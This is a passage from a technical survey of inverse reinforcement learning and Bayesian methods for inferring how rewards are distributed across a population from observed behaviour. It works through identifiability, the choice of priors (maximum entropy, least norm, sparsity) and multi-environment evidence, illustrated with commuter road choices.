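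A more reliable test is to change the prior along the fibres and update again. If a quantity changes, it isn't identified, though it may also not be identified if it stays the same under only a few priors. The share of agents with y above 2 is 50% under all three priors in the table, as it must be under any consistent distribution. The share with θ₁ greater than θ₂ ranges from 22% to 78%, so it isn't identified.

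A strong enough prior can also remove the ambiguity by assumption. Florens and Simoni discuss a variable that is normal with mean θ₁ + θ₂ and variance 1, and a prior that puts all its probability on the line θ₁ = θ₂. The model then counts as identified in the Bayesian sense, because each value of the sum leaves only one possible pair of values for θ₁ and θ₂. They call this kind of identification "completely artificial". For the commuters, using such a prior would mean assuming that everyone cares equally about scenery and quiet.

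### Ordinary Bayesian inference about one agent

As one commuter makes more choices, the ordinary Bayesian posterior for their reward concentrates on a single fibre. If the commuter's y is 2, the prior with variances of 9 and 1 gives θ₁ a normal posterior with mean 1.8 and standard deviation 0.95, and further choices between the same two roads do not narrow that distribution.

Suppose an analyst applies the same method to a population by mistake. The analyst has an exact value of y for each of 100 commuters, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, but treats the values as 100 noisy measurements of one shared reward. Under the prior with variances of 9 and 1, the posterior for θ₁ + θ₂ has a mean of about 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. The analyst would conclude that every commuter has a y close to 2, when almost a third have a y below 1 or above 3.

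Another mistake is to treat the observed density as a likelihood, which means leaving f_pred out of the update and rescaling the result. With prior variances of 1 and 1, this gives y a mean of 1.33 and a variance of 0.67, a compromise between the data and the prior's prediction of a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. Butler and colleagues explain that in ordinary Bayesian inference the prior always keeps some influence, even in directions that the data inform, while their update discards the prior's predictions about observed behaviour. They accept that the ordinary approach may be better if the process behind the prior is more reliable than the measurements.

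White and colleagues combine the two methods by using the updated population distribution as the prior for a new individual. They prove that, for linear maps and normal distributions, this never makes the individual's posterior less precise, by two standard measures, than using the original prior with the same covariance. But the estimate of the quantity of interest doesn't always become more precise. For a new commuter whose y is known exactly, the original and updated priors give identical posteriors for θ₁, because they have the same conditional distribution on that fibre. Data on other commuters who chose between the same two roads, however many there were, would not help to tell whether this one likes scenery or quiet.

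### Hierarchical inference about a population

A hierarchical Bayesian model suits a population better. It gives each agent its own reward, treats those rewards as draws from an unknown population distribution, and places a prior over that distribution. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that groups agents into types without fixing the number of types in advance. A concentration parameter controls how likely the model is to add a new type.

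One test of the model used a 10-by-10 grid of coloured objects and 20 trajectories from two types of simulated agent, one attracted to red and averse to blue and the other the reverse. After 500 rounds of sampling, the model had found two types and assigned every trajectory correctly, but it was less successful at recovering the rewards. With all weight vectors scaled to length 1, the recovered weights were on average 1.36 from the true ones, almost as far apart as perpendicular vectors, which differ by 1.41. A standard method that fits one reward to all agents had an error of 1.19 on a similar measure. Behaviour alone can be enough to sort agents into types and may still not determine their weights. The default grid also contained no blue objects, so the blue-seeking agents could only show that they avoided red.

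A hierarchical model still depends on the prior. Suppose the weights on scenery and quiet are normal across commuters, with known variances and unknown means m₁ and m₂. Perfect data on y show that m₁ + m₂ = 2. If the analyst's priors for m₁ and m₂ are independent and normal with mean 0 and variances of 9 and 1, the posterior for m₁ has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.95. These are the same numbers as for the single commuter, but they now describe a population average.

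The hierarchical model has the advantage of showing that the average weight on scenery remains uncertain. Its posterior covers many populations, and the average weight has a standard deviation of 0.95 across them. The single update returns one population, with an average weight of 1.8, and doesn't indicate that others fit just as well. But the hierarchical model's standard deviation also comes from the prior, so it measures the uncertainty the analyst chose to express, and observing more commuters would not reduce it.

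### Noisy data and repeated updating

So far the observer has known each agent's y. If the observer instead sees only one choice from each agent, the same reward can produce different records, and applying Jeffrey's rule once no longer fits the data.

Let P(x | θ) be the probability that an agent with reward θ produces the record x, and let ν(x) be the observed share of x. Starting from a distribution μ₀, compute for each record the posterior over the rewards that could have produced it, then average these posteriors using the observed shares:

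μₜ₊₁(θ) = Σ ν(x) · μₜ(θ)P(x | θ)/Pₜ(x),

where the sum runs over records and Pₜ(x) is the share of x that μₜ predicts. Then repeat with the new distribution. Jacobs (2021), in *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong*, proved that a step of this kind never increases the relative entropy of the data from the prediction. Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025), in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, give a shorter proof by showing that the procedure is an instance of expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm for fitting models with hidden variables. Each step increases the likelihood of the data or leaves it unchanged.

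To see how the starting point matters, suppose there are three types of commuter. One type practically never takes the scenic, quiet road, one takes it half the time and one practically always takes it. The observer records one choice from each commuter and finds that 50% took the road. Any population with equal numbers of the "never" and "always" types fits, whatever the share of the "half the time" type. From a start that heavily favours the "always" type, repeated updating gives:

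| | Never | Half the time | Always | Predicted share taking the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 10% | 10% | 80% | 85% |
| After one step | 33.3% | 19.6% | 47.1% | 56.9% |
| After two steps | 38.6% | 20.0% | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Limit | 40% | 20% | 40% | 50% |

If the procedure starts at 10%, 80% and 10%, it doesn't move, because the prediction already matches the observed 50%. One starting point therefore leads to a population in which 20% of commuters are indifferent, and the other to one in which 80% are, and both fit perfectly. If the indifferent type starts with zero probability, it stays at zero, because each step multiplies the current probability.

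One step isn't enough because it changes the assumed behaviour of the types. After the first step in the table, the calculation puts 19.6% of commuters in the indifferent group, but only 15% of that group took the road, when it should be half under the analyst's model. Restoring that assumption means the result no longer matches the observed behaviour, so another step is needed. In the noiseless case, each reward determines its record, so a single step fits exactly.

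The limit is also no longer the consistent distribution closest to the starting point. In this example, the limit is 40%, 20% and 40%, but the consistent distribution with the smallest relative entropy from the start is 42.5%, 15% and 42.5%. *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) characterises a single noisy step. If we draw a sample of agents from the current distribution and condition on the records they produced, the updated distribution is the one whose own random samples best match the result, as measured by relative entropy. This justifies each step but doesn't single out the limit among the distributions that fit.

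Hoang and Koch (2026), in *Source Distribution Estimation by Posterior Averaging*, apply the procedure to simulators with intractable likelihoods. In each round they simulate data from the current distribution, train a neural network to estimate the posterior for any observation, and average the estimated posteriors over the real data. This averaging does not change any distribution that fits the data exactly.

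They tested the method on three simulators with 10,000 observations each, and measured the fit by how well a classifier could tell simulated data from real data. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance. On a predator–prey model, the better of their two versions scored between 0.64 and 0.68 from three different starting priors, while earlier methods scored at least 0.96. From a fourth starting prior, which excluded more of the true parameter values, their two versions scored 0.90 and 0.98.

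Hoang and Koch judge the methods only by how well they reproduce the data, and warn that a distribution with a good score may still put probability where an expert would not. In the commuter example, the populations with 20% and 80% indifferent would both get a perfect score.

### Should relative entropy justify the rule?

The chain-rule proof can make the update seem to follow logically from the data. According to *Lüders' and quantum Jeffrey's rules as entropic projections* (2014), Williams was the first to derive both Bayes' rule and Jeffrey's rule by minimising relative entropy under constraints. Giffin (2008) argues in *Maximum Entropy* that this minimisation is the universal method for processing information and that both rules are special cases of it. On that view, an analyst who has a prior and the observed distribution of behaviour needs no further reason to adopt the update.

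Wagner disagrees. Jeffrey's rule requires a judgement that the probabilities within each event should stay as they were. Minimising relative entropy produces the same formula without that judgement, a practice that Diaconis and Zabell called "mechanical updating". Wagner considers the agreement a fluke, because the two methods can differ when the evidence concerns overlapping events.

Suppose three rewards R₁, R₂ and R₃ have equal prior probability. Half of the evidence supports "R₁ or R₂" and the other half supports "R₂ or R₃", with nothing to separate the rewards within either group. Wagner's generalisation of Jeffrey's rule splits each half according to the prior, which gives the rewards probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Minimising relative entropy uses only the constraints that each group must have a probability of at least one half. The prior already gives each group two thirds, so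 this method leaves each reward at one third.

Wagner's result depends on the judgement that the prior still applies within each group, so someone who rejects that judgement need not accept the counterexample. But the dispute shows that an analyst of rewards has to defend the claim that agents with the same behaviour are still divided among rewards in the proportions the prior implies.

That claim can be false even if the prior was once perfectly accurate. Suppose that last year the weights on scenery and quiet were independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Since then, construction noise has raised every commuter's weight on quiet by 2 and left tastes for scenery unchanged. The observer now finds that y has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2. Updating last year's distribution gives both weights a mean of 1. The updated distribution fits y exactly, and no other distribution that does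 so is closer to last year's in relative entropy, but the true means are 0 for scenery and 2 for quiet.

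## Is any prior neutral?

An analyst often has no evidence about how agents with the same behaviour differ in their rewards, and may want a neutral prior that fills in what the data leave open without adding further assumptions. Researchers have proposed spreading probability as widely as possible, keeping rewards as small as possible, giving every policy equal weight, and preferring the simplest reward. There are reasonable arguments for each rule, but each depends on a choice that behaviour can't settle, such as the units in which the analyst measures a taste.

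### Maximum entropy

The entropy of a distribution with density f is

H = −∫ f(θ) log f(θ) dθ.

*Sourcerer* (Vetter, Moss and colleagues, 2024) chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those consistent with the data, on the principle that a good choice should assume as little as possible. Entropy is higher when a distribution is more spread out, and on a bounded region the uniform distribution has the most.

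The maximum-entropy rule can never select two different answers. Suppose two different consistent distributions tied for the highest entropy. An equal mixture of them would also be consistent, and because −x log x is strictly concave, the mixture would have more entropy than either, which is a contradiction. Proving that a highest-entropy distribution exists requires further conditions, including bounds on the parameters.

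Vetter and colleagues illustrate the rule with the map |θ|, which also applied in the earlier case of the commuters whose road names were missing from the records. Any share of those commuters could be scenery lovers, and maximum entropy sets the share at one half. This is a stronger claim than it sounds, because it implies that half of all commuters dislike scenery, and a planner who believed that would see no point in building scenic roads.

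The bounds can matter as much as the rule. In the example of the scenic, quiet road, with no bounds on the weights, an analyst can always raise the entropy by spreading agents further along the line θ₁ + θ₂ = y, so there is no maximum. With bounds, the rule spreads agents evenly over the permitted part of the line. For agents with y = 2, this gives:

| Bounds on θ₁ | Bounds on θ₂ | Mean of θ₁ | Mean of θ₂ | Share who dislike quiet |
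| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 1 | 1 | 44% |
| 0 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 5 | −3 | 80% |

In the last row, the analyst knows that nobody dislikes scenery but doesn't know whether anyone dislikes quiet. Because of this gap, the rule yields the finding that most of these commuters dislike quiet.

Maximum entropy is good at preserving the range of parameters that fit the data. Vetter and colleagues train a neural network to generate parameters, with an objective that combines high entropy and a close match between simulated and observed data. They check the match with a classifier test like Hoang and Koch's, where 50% is a perfect score. On a simulated jointed arm with four parameters and two outputs, the classifier scored 51% with or without the entropy term. But the estimated distribution had an entropy of 3.75 with the term and only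 1.59 without it. Without the term, the method had settled on a much narrower range of parameters than the data required.

They found the same pattern when they fitted a 13-parameter model of a neuron to 1,033 recordings from the motor cortex of mice, although the fit was looser, with a classifier score of about 61%. They warn that without the entropy term an estimate may ignore entire regions of the parameter space. If someone later used that estimate as a prior for a new individual, no amount of data could restore a reward to which it gave zero probability.

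Raising the entropy can reduce accuracy, though. On a predator–prey model, the entropy term raised entropy from −1.34 to 0.29, while the classifier's score worsened from 52% to 57%. The true distribution also need not be the one with the most entropy. In one test, Vetter and colleagues generated the data from five parameters, each uniform between −3 and 3, which gives an entropy of 5 log 6, or about 8.96. Their method returned a distribution that was more spread out than the true one, with an entropy of 9.81, and the classifier scored 53%, the same as without the entropy term. Vetter and colleagues accept this outcome because they aim for a unique and cautious answer, which may not be the true distribution.

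### Uniform over what?

Li and colleagues derive a formula for the maximum-entropy solution:

f(θ) = f_obs(G(θ)) / ∫ δ(G(θ) − G(θ′)) dθ′.

Here δ is the Dirac delta, which selects the θ′ that produce the same behaviour as θ, so the integral measures how much of the parameter space lies close to θ's fibre. The formula is the update from the previous section with a flat prior. Since f depends on θ only through G(θ), it is constant on each fibre, and Li and colleagues describe the result as a uniform distribution over the fibre.

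That description can mislead because a constant density spreads probability evenly over area, which is different from spreading it evenly along a curve. Suppose two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, lie between 0 and 1, and the only output is their product, G(θ) = θ₁θ₂. The parameters with a product between 0.1 and 0.101 form a thin band along a curve. The band's width at each point is about 0.001 divided by the size of the gradient of G, which is √(θ₁² + θ₂²). The gradient is about 0.45 in the middle of the curve, where both parameters are near 0.32, and about 1 at the ends, where one parameter is 1 and the other is 0.1. The band is therefore more than twice as wide in the middle, so a constant density puts more than twice as much probability there per unit of length.

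In general, for a single output, the maximum-entropy solution has a probability per unit length along a fibre proportional to 1/|∇G|. It is uniform along the fibre only if the size of the gradient is constant there. The size is constant along each fibre in both examples that Li and colleagues work through by hand, a linear map and the distance from a fixed point, so neither example shows that the solution can be non-uniform.

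Uy and Grigoriu's experiment, described earlier, used this product. Their reconstruction missed the true distribution because it spread probability evenly by length. The maximum-entropy formula would have recovered the true distribution exactly, because that distribution happened to be uniform over the square. If it had been different, the formula could have failed as well.

### Dependence on coordinates

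Even with area and length kept apart, "evenly" has no meaning until the analyst chooses how to measure the parameters. Suppose each agent's weights on scenery (θ₁) and quiet (θ₂) are at least 0 and sum to 1. If θ₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, half of the agents care more about scenery than about quiet. If θ₁² is uniform instead, three quarters do, because θ₁ exceeds ½ whenever θ₁² exceeds ¼.

Nobody may have much reason to measure a taste by its square, but some alternatives are natural. The number e^θ₁ is the factor by which scenery multiplies an agent's odds of taking a road, and statisticians often report effects in this form. The same fibre then gives:

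| Quantity spread evenly along the fibre | Share with θ₁ > θ₂ |
| --- | --- |
| θ₁, the weight on scenery | 50% |
| θ₁² | 75% |
| e^θ₁, the effect of scenery on the odds | 62% |
| e^θ₂, the effect of quiet on the odds | 38% |

All four distributions fit the data equally well, and each is the "uninformative" choice for someone who thinks in that quantity.

Entropy depends on coordinates in the same way. If an analyst replaces a parameter θ with φ = g(θ), where g is smooth and increasing, the entropy becomes

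H(φ) = H(θ) + E[log g′(θ)].

Vetter and colleagues point out that a linear change of scale only adds a constant, which doesn't change the ranking of distributions. Measuring distance in miles or kilometres makes no difference, as long as the analyst also converts the bounds. With a nonlinear change, the added term varies between distributions. For φ = θ₁², it is the average of log(2θ₁), which favours distributions with large weights on scenery.

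The Jeffreys prior is a standard remedy because it gives the same distribution in every coordinate system, and Vetter and colleagues mention it as an alternative to maximum entropy. Its density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the distribution of the data changes with each parameter. That determinant is zero whenever some direction is unidentified. For the scenic, quiet road, the information from one choice is the same matrix as the Hessian found earlier, and its determinant is 0 for every θ. The Jeffreys prior measures distance between parameter values by how much the distribution of the data changes, so it cannot provide a prior over directions in which that distribution stays the same.

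### The smallest reward that fits

Another option is to attribute no more reward to agents than their behaviour requires. Li and colleagues look for the consistent distribution with the smallest average |θ|², the squared distance from zero. They prove that this distribution gives every agent with behaviour y the parameters h(y), the point on the fibre of y closest to zero.

The proof uses the fact that any θ lies on the fibre of G(θ), so |h(G(θ))|² ≤ |θ|². Averaging both sides over any consistent distribution shows that moving every agent to the closest point can't increase the average of |θ|². For a linear map y = Aθ with linearly independent outputs and no bounds on the parameters, the closest point is the usual least-norm solution, h(y) = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y.

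This rule works without bounds on the weights, and it gives a single answer whenever each fibre has only one closest point. It also tends not to infer strong tastes from weak evidence. For the scenic, quiet road, it sets θ₁ = θ₂ = y/2 for everyone. The earlier population with weights of 101 and −99 fits equally well, but most people would find the least-norm answer more plausible.

But the least-norm rule puts all of a fibre's probability on one point, so under it agents who behave alike have identical rewards. If the city then offers a scenic but noisy road and a quiet but dull one, the least-norm population splits 50–50, with every commuter indifferent. Maximum entropy with bounds of −10 and 10 also predicts an even split at y = 2, but most commuters in that population strongly prefer one road. A planner who can build only one of the roads would upset nobody in the first population and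 almost half of the second.

Li and colleagues illustrate the contrast with parameters that lie in a disc of radius 1 centred on the point (1, 1). The output is the distance r from the centre, so the fibres are rings. Maximum entropy spreads probability evenly around each ring. Least norm puts it all on (1 − r/√2, 1 − r/√2), the point on the ring nearest the origin. Moving the origin would change the least-norm solution, even though the origin has no connection with the data.

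Unlike maximum entropy, least norm also depends on units. Suppose the quiet road is 10 decibels quieter than the alternative, and the analyst measures the taste for quiet per decibel, as a weight w, so that θ₂ = 10w. Minimizing θ₁² + w² subject to θ₁ + 10w = y gives θ₁ = y/101 and w = 10y/101. Quiet now accounts for 99% of y instead of 50%, because the same taste for quiet adds less to the norm when it is measured per decibel.

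### Equal weight for every policy

A common default prior for sequential tasks draws each reward independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Ramachandran and Amir proposed a prior of this kind in 2007, when they introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that this default favours some policies over others.

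One of their examples can be restated in terms of two towns. A person in the first town can stay in the only job there or move permanently to the second town, which offers a choice of two jobs. A policy must specify which job the person would take in the second town even if they never go, so there are four deterministic policies. When the future counts almost as much as the present, the reward for the move itself hardly matters, and staying is optimal only if the job in the first town is the best of the three. This has probability one third, so the two staying policies get one sixth each and the two moving policies get one third each.

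Lazzati and Metelli call this a bias, since an uninformative prior ought to make all four policies equally likely. Whether it is a bias depends on what the analyst wants the prior to be neutral about. If each of the three jobs is equally likely to suit a person best, people should move twice as often as they stay, so a prior that treats the jobs alike can't also treat the policies alike. Although the default prior can favour some policies within a single environment, Lazzati and Metelli also prove that it weights all deterministic policies equally on average across environments whose transition probabilities are drawn uniformly at random.

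Lazzati and Metelli's replacement builds on the earlier formula that splits a reward into a value v(s) for each state and a loss δ(s, a) for each action the agent avoids. They make these values and losses, rather than the rewards, uniform within fixed limits. Converting values and losses into rewards stretches volume by an amount that depends on the policy, so they adjust the limits on v to compensate. Every deterministic policy then has the same probability. For softmax agents, the policy determines the losses, so only v varies. Each policy whose action probabilities are not too close to zero therefore gets the same weight without adjustment.

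When the observer already knows the population's behaviour, giving policies equal weight has no effect, because the update keeps only the prior's conditional distributions on the fibres. The only part of the proposal that matters in this case is the even spread of v, which depends on the choice of coordinates as much as an even spread of θ₁ does.

#### The average reward on a fibre

Under an even spread, v averages to zero because its limits are symmetric around zero. The average reward on the fibre of a softmax policy π is therefore τ log π(a | s), the familiar reward with v = 0. If the agent applies the softmax formula to ordinary values instead of smoothed ones, the average is τ log(π(a | s)/max π(b | s)), where the maximum is over actions b. For an agent that always chooses optimally, the average reward in the states it visits, after rescaling, is 1 for the action it takes and 0 for the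 others.

Lazzati and Metelli use these averages to decide how to act in a new environment, because the policy that is optimal for the average reward also has the best average performance across a fibre. As a description of a population, the averages have the same fault as the least-norm solution, since they leave no variation in reward among agents who behave alike.

They tested the method on 10-by-10 grids, where an agent can move in four directions or stay put. One demonstrator moved right for a few steps and stopped. A new grid reversed the controls, so pressing "right" moved the agent left. An agent planning with the average reward tried to repeat the demonstrator's key presses in the cells the demonstrator had visited. It behaved much like an agent trained to match how often the demonstrator took each action in each cell, as closely as the new grid allowed. Planning with a reward drawn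 at random from the fibre instead led to behaviour that bore little relation to the demonstration.

These simulations have no true reward to compare with, so they show what behaviour the average rewards encourage but not whether the demonstrator would have wanted it. Someone who pressed "right" to get to a cell on the right would press "left" once the controls were reversed, but the average reward assigns value to the key presses themselves. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier researchers had considered the reward log π and found that it can cause errors in new environments, but they defend it as the best choice on average when the analyst has no further information.

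Some technical choices also affect the results. The formula for softmax agents needs a probability for actions in cells the demonstrator never visited. Lazzati and Metelli set it to one in a million, which makes the reward in those cells about −14. This value did not come from any demonstration, but it makes their agents hurry back to visited cells.

#### What stays arbitrary

The new prior changes with the environment, the discount factor and the assumed behaviour map. If the same people moved to a city with a different road network, the prior for their tastes would change even though their tastes had not. Lazzati and Metelli admit that this may seem odd, but reply that they use the prior as a mathematical tool for making decisions and don't assume that rewards really follow it. Someone who wants to know how rewards are distributed can't give this reply, because the prior's conditional distributions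 become part of their answer.

Equal weighting also does not carry over to a new environment. In another of their examples, a person in one place chooses between two activities, and a second place offers only one. The prior gives each of the two activities an even chance of being the better one. Suppose the person must later choose between doing the first activity forever and moving to the second place forever. If the limits on rewards and losses are both 1, the prior gives staying about a 40% chance of being optimal and moving about 60%. It favours moving because it lets the first activity's reward fall well below the range allowed for the second place. An analyst could rebalance the prior for the new choice, but it would then be unbalanced for the original one.

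### Simple rewards

Scientists usually prefer simple explanations, and a simple reward may also be easier to understand and more likely to hold in new situations. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study softmax agents whose rewards may change over time. Citing Occam's razor, they look for the reward that reproduces the policy with the fewest changes. In a second version, they look for a reward that combines the fewest features.

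Their algorithm for the first version works backwards from the end of the task. It finds the longest final stretch that a single constant reward can explain, starts a new stretch where that fails, and repeats. Shehab and colleagues prove that this always finds the smallest possible number of changes and runs in polynomial time.

Assuming that the reward changes only a few times greatly restricts which policies can be explained. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 periods, a reward that may differ in every period has 200 numbers, while the policy supplies 150, which leaves 50 unidentified directions. A constant reward has only 40 numbers, so most policies have no constant reward that fits them. If one does fit, that is real evidence for the assumption, whereas the data never test maximum entropy or least norm in this way. Even so, the answer may not be unique. The algorithm accepts any constant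 reward that explains a stretch, and it works backward from the last period, placing each change as early as the data allow. It can also mistake gradual drift for a sudden change, because a reward that shifts slightly in every period has the largest possible number of changes.

Another kind of simplicity is sparsity, which means having as few non-zero reward numbers as possible. In the earlier example of the commuter between home and office, six rewards tie for sparsest, each with two non-zero numbers. The table shows four of them and the rewards selected by two other rules. The last column shows how often the commuter would stay at the office if only one decision were left.

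| Rule | Stay home | Go to the office | Stay at the office | Go home | Stays for the last decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over v | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 80% |
| Least norm | −0.73 | 0.04 | 0.73 | −0.04 | 68% |
| Sparse: likes being at the office | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 50% |
| Sparse: dislikes being at home | −1.54 | −1.54 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Sparse: likes ending up at the office | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 80% |
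| Sparse: loves the trip in, hates the trip home | 0 | 13.86 | 0 | −13.86 | Almost 100% |

Shehab and colleagues note that an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. This is the general form of the ambiguity between the first two sparse rewards, and counting the non-zero numbers in each reward does not distinguish them.

Sparsity also depends on the features the analyst starts with. For the scenic, quiet road, the sparsest rewards put all the weight on scenery or all of it on quiet. If the analyst instead describes tastes by the total weight θ₁ + θ₂ and the difference θ₁ − θ₂, the sparsest rewards set the difference to zero, so everyone cares equally about both. Minimising |θ₁| + |θ₂|, a looser version of sparsity, doesn't determine the split when y is positive, because every split with two non-negative weights has the same total.

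In practice, priors are often chosen for convenience. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume a Gaussian process prior with mean zero and unit variance "for simplicity", and note that other priors could be used. They also observe that some earlier methods in effect place a sparsity prior on the reward by pushing it towards zero. They object that two other popular rules select for certain desirable qualities and so may reject the true reward because it lacks them. The same objection applies to every rule in the table.

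### When the behaviour map is unknown too

All of these rules assume that the observer knows the behaviour map G. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward and a planner, which plays the role of G. Any reward can then explain any policy, because some planner always maps that reward to that policy.

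Suppose a commuter chooses the scenic, quiet road 88% of the time. They may follow the softmax formula with θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 and τ = 1. They may instead have θ₁ + θ₂ = −2 and systematically favour what they like least, which corresponds to τ = −1. Or they may want nothing in particular and choose this way from habit.

Most people would dismiss the second explanation as absurd, and might hope that a preference for simple explanations would rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it does not, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Suppose the shortest program for the true pair has length L. Add a routine that runs the true planner on the true reward to get the policy, and then outputs one of three substitutes:

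- a planner that always takes the action with the highest reward, and a reward that favours whatever the policy does
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest reward, and the opposite reward
- a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy, with a reward of zero

The routine has the same length c for every agent, so each substitute has a program of length at most L + c. The true pair can therefore be simpler than the substitutes by at most a small constant. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair is probably more complex than the substitutes, because an account of what people want and where they go wrong contains more information than their behaviour does. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, such as which behaviour counts as a mistake, that observation alone can't supply.

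Studying a whole population does not weaken the argument. If a thousand people share one planner and have different rewards, the same routine converts all of them and adds no more complexity than it would for one person. Suppose the average of y across commuters is 2, and a share w of them, chosen independently of y, have the reversed planner. The average of θ₁ + θ₂ is then 2 − 4w, which can be anything from 2 to −2, so even the sign of the average taste depends on how many people the analyst assumes are acting against their own wishes.

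Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019, in *Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws of nature with initial conditions, and the same reasoning would imply that simplicity can't separate the two. A trivial law, with initial conditions that encode every event, would be almost as simple as the true account. Yet physicists do seem to discover laws. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that the length of a single program captures what scientists mean by simplicity. But it doesn't supply a better measure, and anyone who relied on one would have to show that it correctly separates wants from mistakes.

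Shah, Gundersen and colleagues (2019) took a more practical approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a neural network to learn the planner from simulated demonstrators with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness. To get round the impossibility result, they assumed either that the observer knows the true reward in some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias, but the network only approximated a planner, and the resulting loss of accuracy outweighed the gain. Both of their assumptions are substantive claims about the demonstrator, and neither follows from a preference for simple explanations.

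## What further evidence would settle the distribution?

More records of the same behaviour make the estimated distribution of behaviour more precise, but they don't show how agents are split among the rewards that produce each behaviour. These sets of rewards are the fibres of the behaviour map, and observing more commuters doesn't change the map.

Observing behaviour through a different map from rewards to behaviour can help narrow down the distribution. If an agent is observed under two maps, its reward must lie on a fibre of each. For example, if a commuter's choices on one pair of roads imply θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 and those on another imply θ₁ − θ₂ = 1, the weights must be (1.5, 0.5). For a population, how much the second map helps depends largely on whether the observer sees the same agents under both.

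### One agent in two environments

In a sequential task, a softmax agent's policy leaves the value v(s) of every state free. Suppose the observer also has the policy that the same reward produces with a different discount factor or different transition probabilities. The formula for the reward then applies twice, and the two results must agree:

τ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − β₁ Σ v₁(s′) p₁(s′ | s, a) = τ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − β₂ Σ v₂(s′) p₂(s′ | s, a).

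With 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 40 linear equations in 20 unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that the equations determine the reward up to a constant if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that is potential shaping in both environments. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, test this condition by computing the rank of the coefficient matrix, which must be 2n − 1 for n states, or 19 here.

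The commuter between home and office, who had β = 0.9 and chose the office 80% of the time from either place, passes the test. Apart from a constant, the rewards that fit have v = 0 at home and v = x at the office, for any x. In the model, a second commuter with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5 has log-odds of log 4 − 0.4x for choosing the office from either place. If the second commuter also chooses the office 80% of the time, x is 0. If the second commuter chooses it 7% of the time, x is about 10, which means the commuter hates the trip in and loves the trip home.

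For a second discount factor β₂, the coefficient of x is 0.9 − β₂. An error of 0.1 in the measured log-odds therefore causes an error of 0.25 in x when β₂ is 0.5, but an error of 10 when β₂ is 0.89. Cao and colleagues warn that, for this reason, a reward can be identifiable in theory and still be very sensitive to estimation error.

The method assumes that both policies come from one reward, but two members of a varied population usually won't share one. The surplus equations provide a partial check. For instance, they require the second commuter's two log-odds to be equal, and if they differ, no single reward explains both commuters. Rolland and colleagues suggest a safer source of data, a single agent whose surroundings change while its reward stays the same.

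Two discount factors in the same environment are enough unless some non-constant function of the state has the same expected next value under every action. Weather is such a function, since nothing a commuter does affects tomorrow's rain. Adding 5 to every reward on sunny days leaves behaviour unchanged in any city, and Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of agents or environments can remove this ambiguity. The ambiguity does not affect predictions as long as nobody can control the weather.

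They illustrate the point with simulated agents on a 100-cell grid where wind pushes them around. Each agent faced a different pattern of winds. The first four each narrowed down the reward, and further agents added nothing. The observer still didn't know the true reward, but every reward that fitted the four agents' behaviour gave the right policy for other wind patterns. In general, behaviour in a new environment is predictable exactly when observing an agent there would not narrow the reward any further.

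Agents that never make mistakes reveal less in each environment, so an observer needs more environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer design them. They show that if rewards depend only on the state, a small number of well-chosen environments can determine everything except the scale and the zero point. Gambles show why this is possible. The observer can set the worst state's reward to 0 and the best state's to 1, then offer the agent a choice between a third state for certain and a gamble between the worst and the best. If the agent takes the certain state when the gamble has a 50% chance of the best one, the third state's reward is at least 0.5. Each further choice can halve the remaining range, so ten choices determine the reward to within a thousandth.

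### Agents that dislike risk

An agent's reward may be random, and if the agent maximises expected reward, its behaviour reveals only the mean. Wu and colleagues can infer more because they assume that the agent dislikes risk. Their method usually treats the agent as maximising the average of its worst 5% of outcomes. In one test, a simulated agent of this kind moved around a 5-by-5 grid with two goals, one of which gave a random reward with mean 1 and variance 1. The agent went to the other, reliable goal in 9 of 10 demonstrations. The method correctly found that both goals were rewarding and that one was variable, while a Bayesian method based on expected reward missed the variability.

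The demonstrations alone don't require this conclusion. For a normal reward with mean m and standard deviation s, the average of the worst 5% of outcomes is m − 2.06s. An agent that values rewards by this average treats a reward with m = 1 and s = 1 the same as a certain loss of 1.06. Either reward would explain why the agent avoids the goal, so choosing between them requires something other than behaviour. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not recover a unique true reward and that its answer depends on the prior and the assumed family of distributions.

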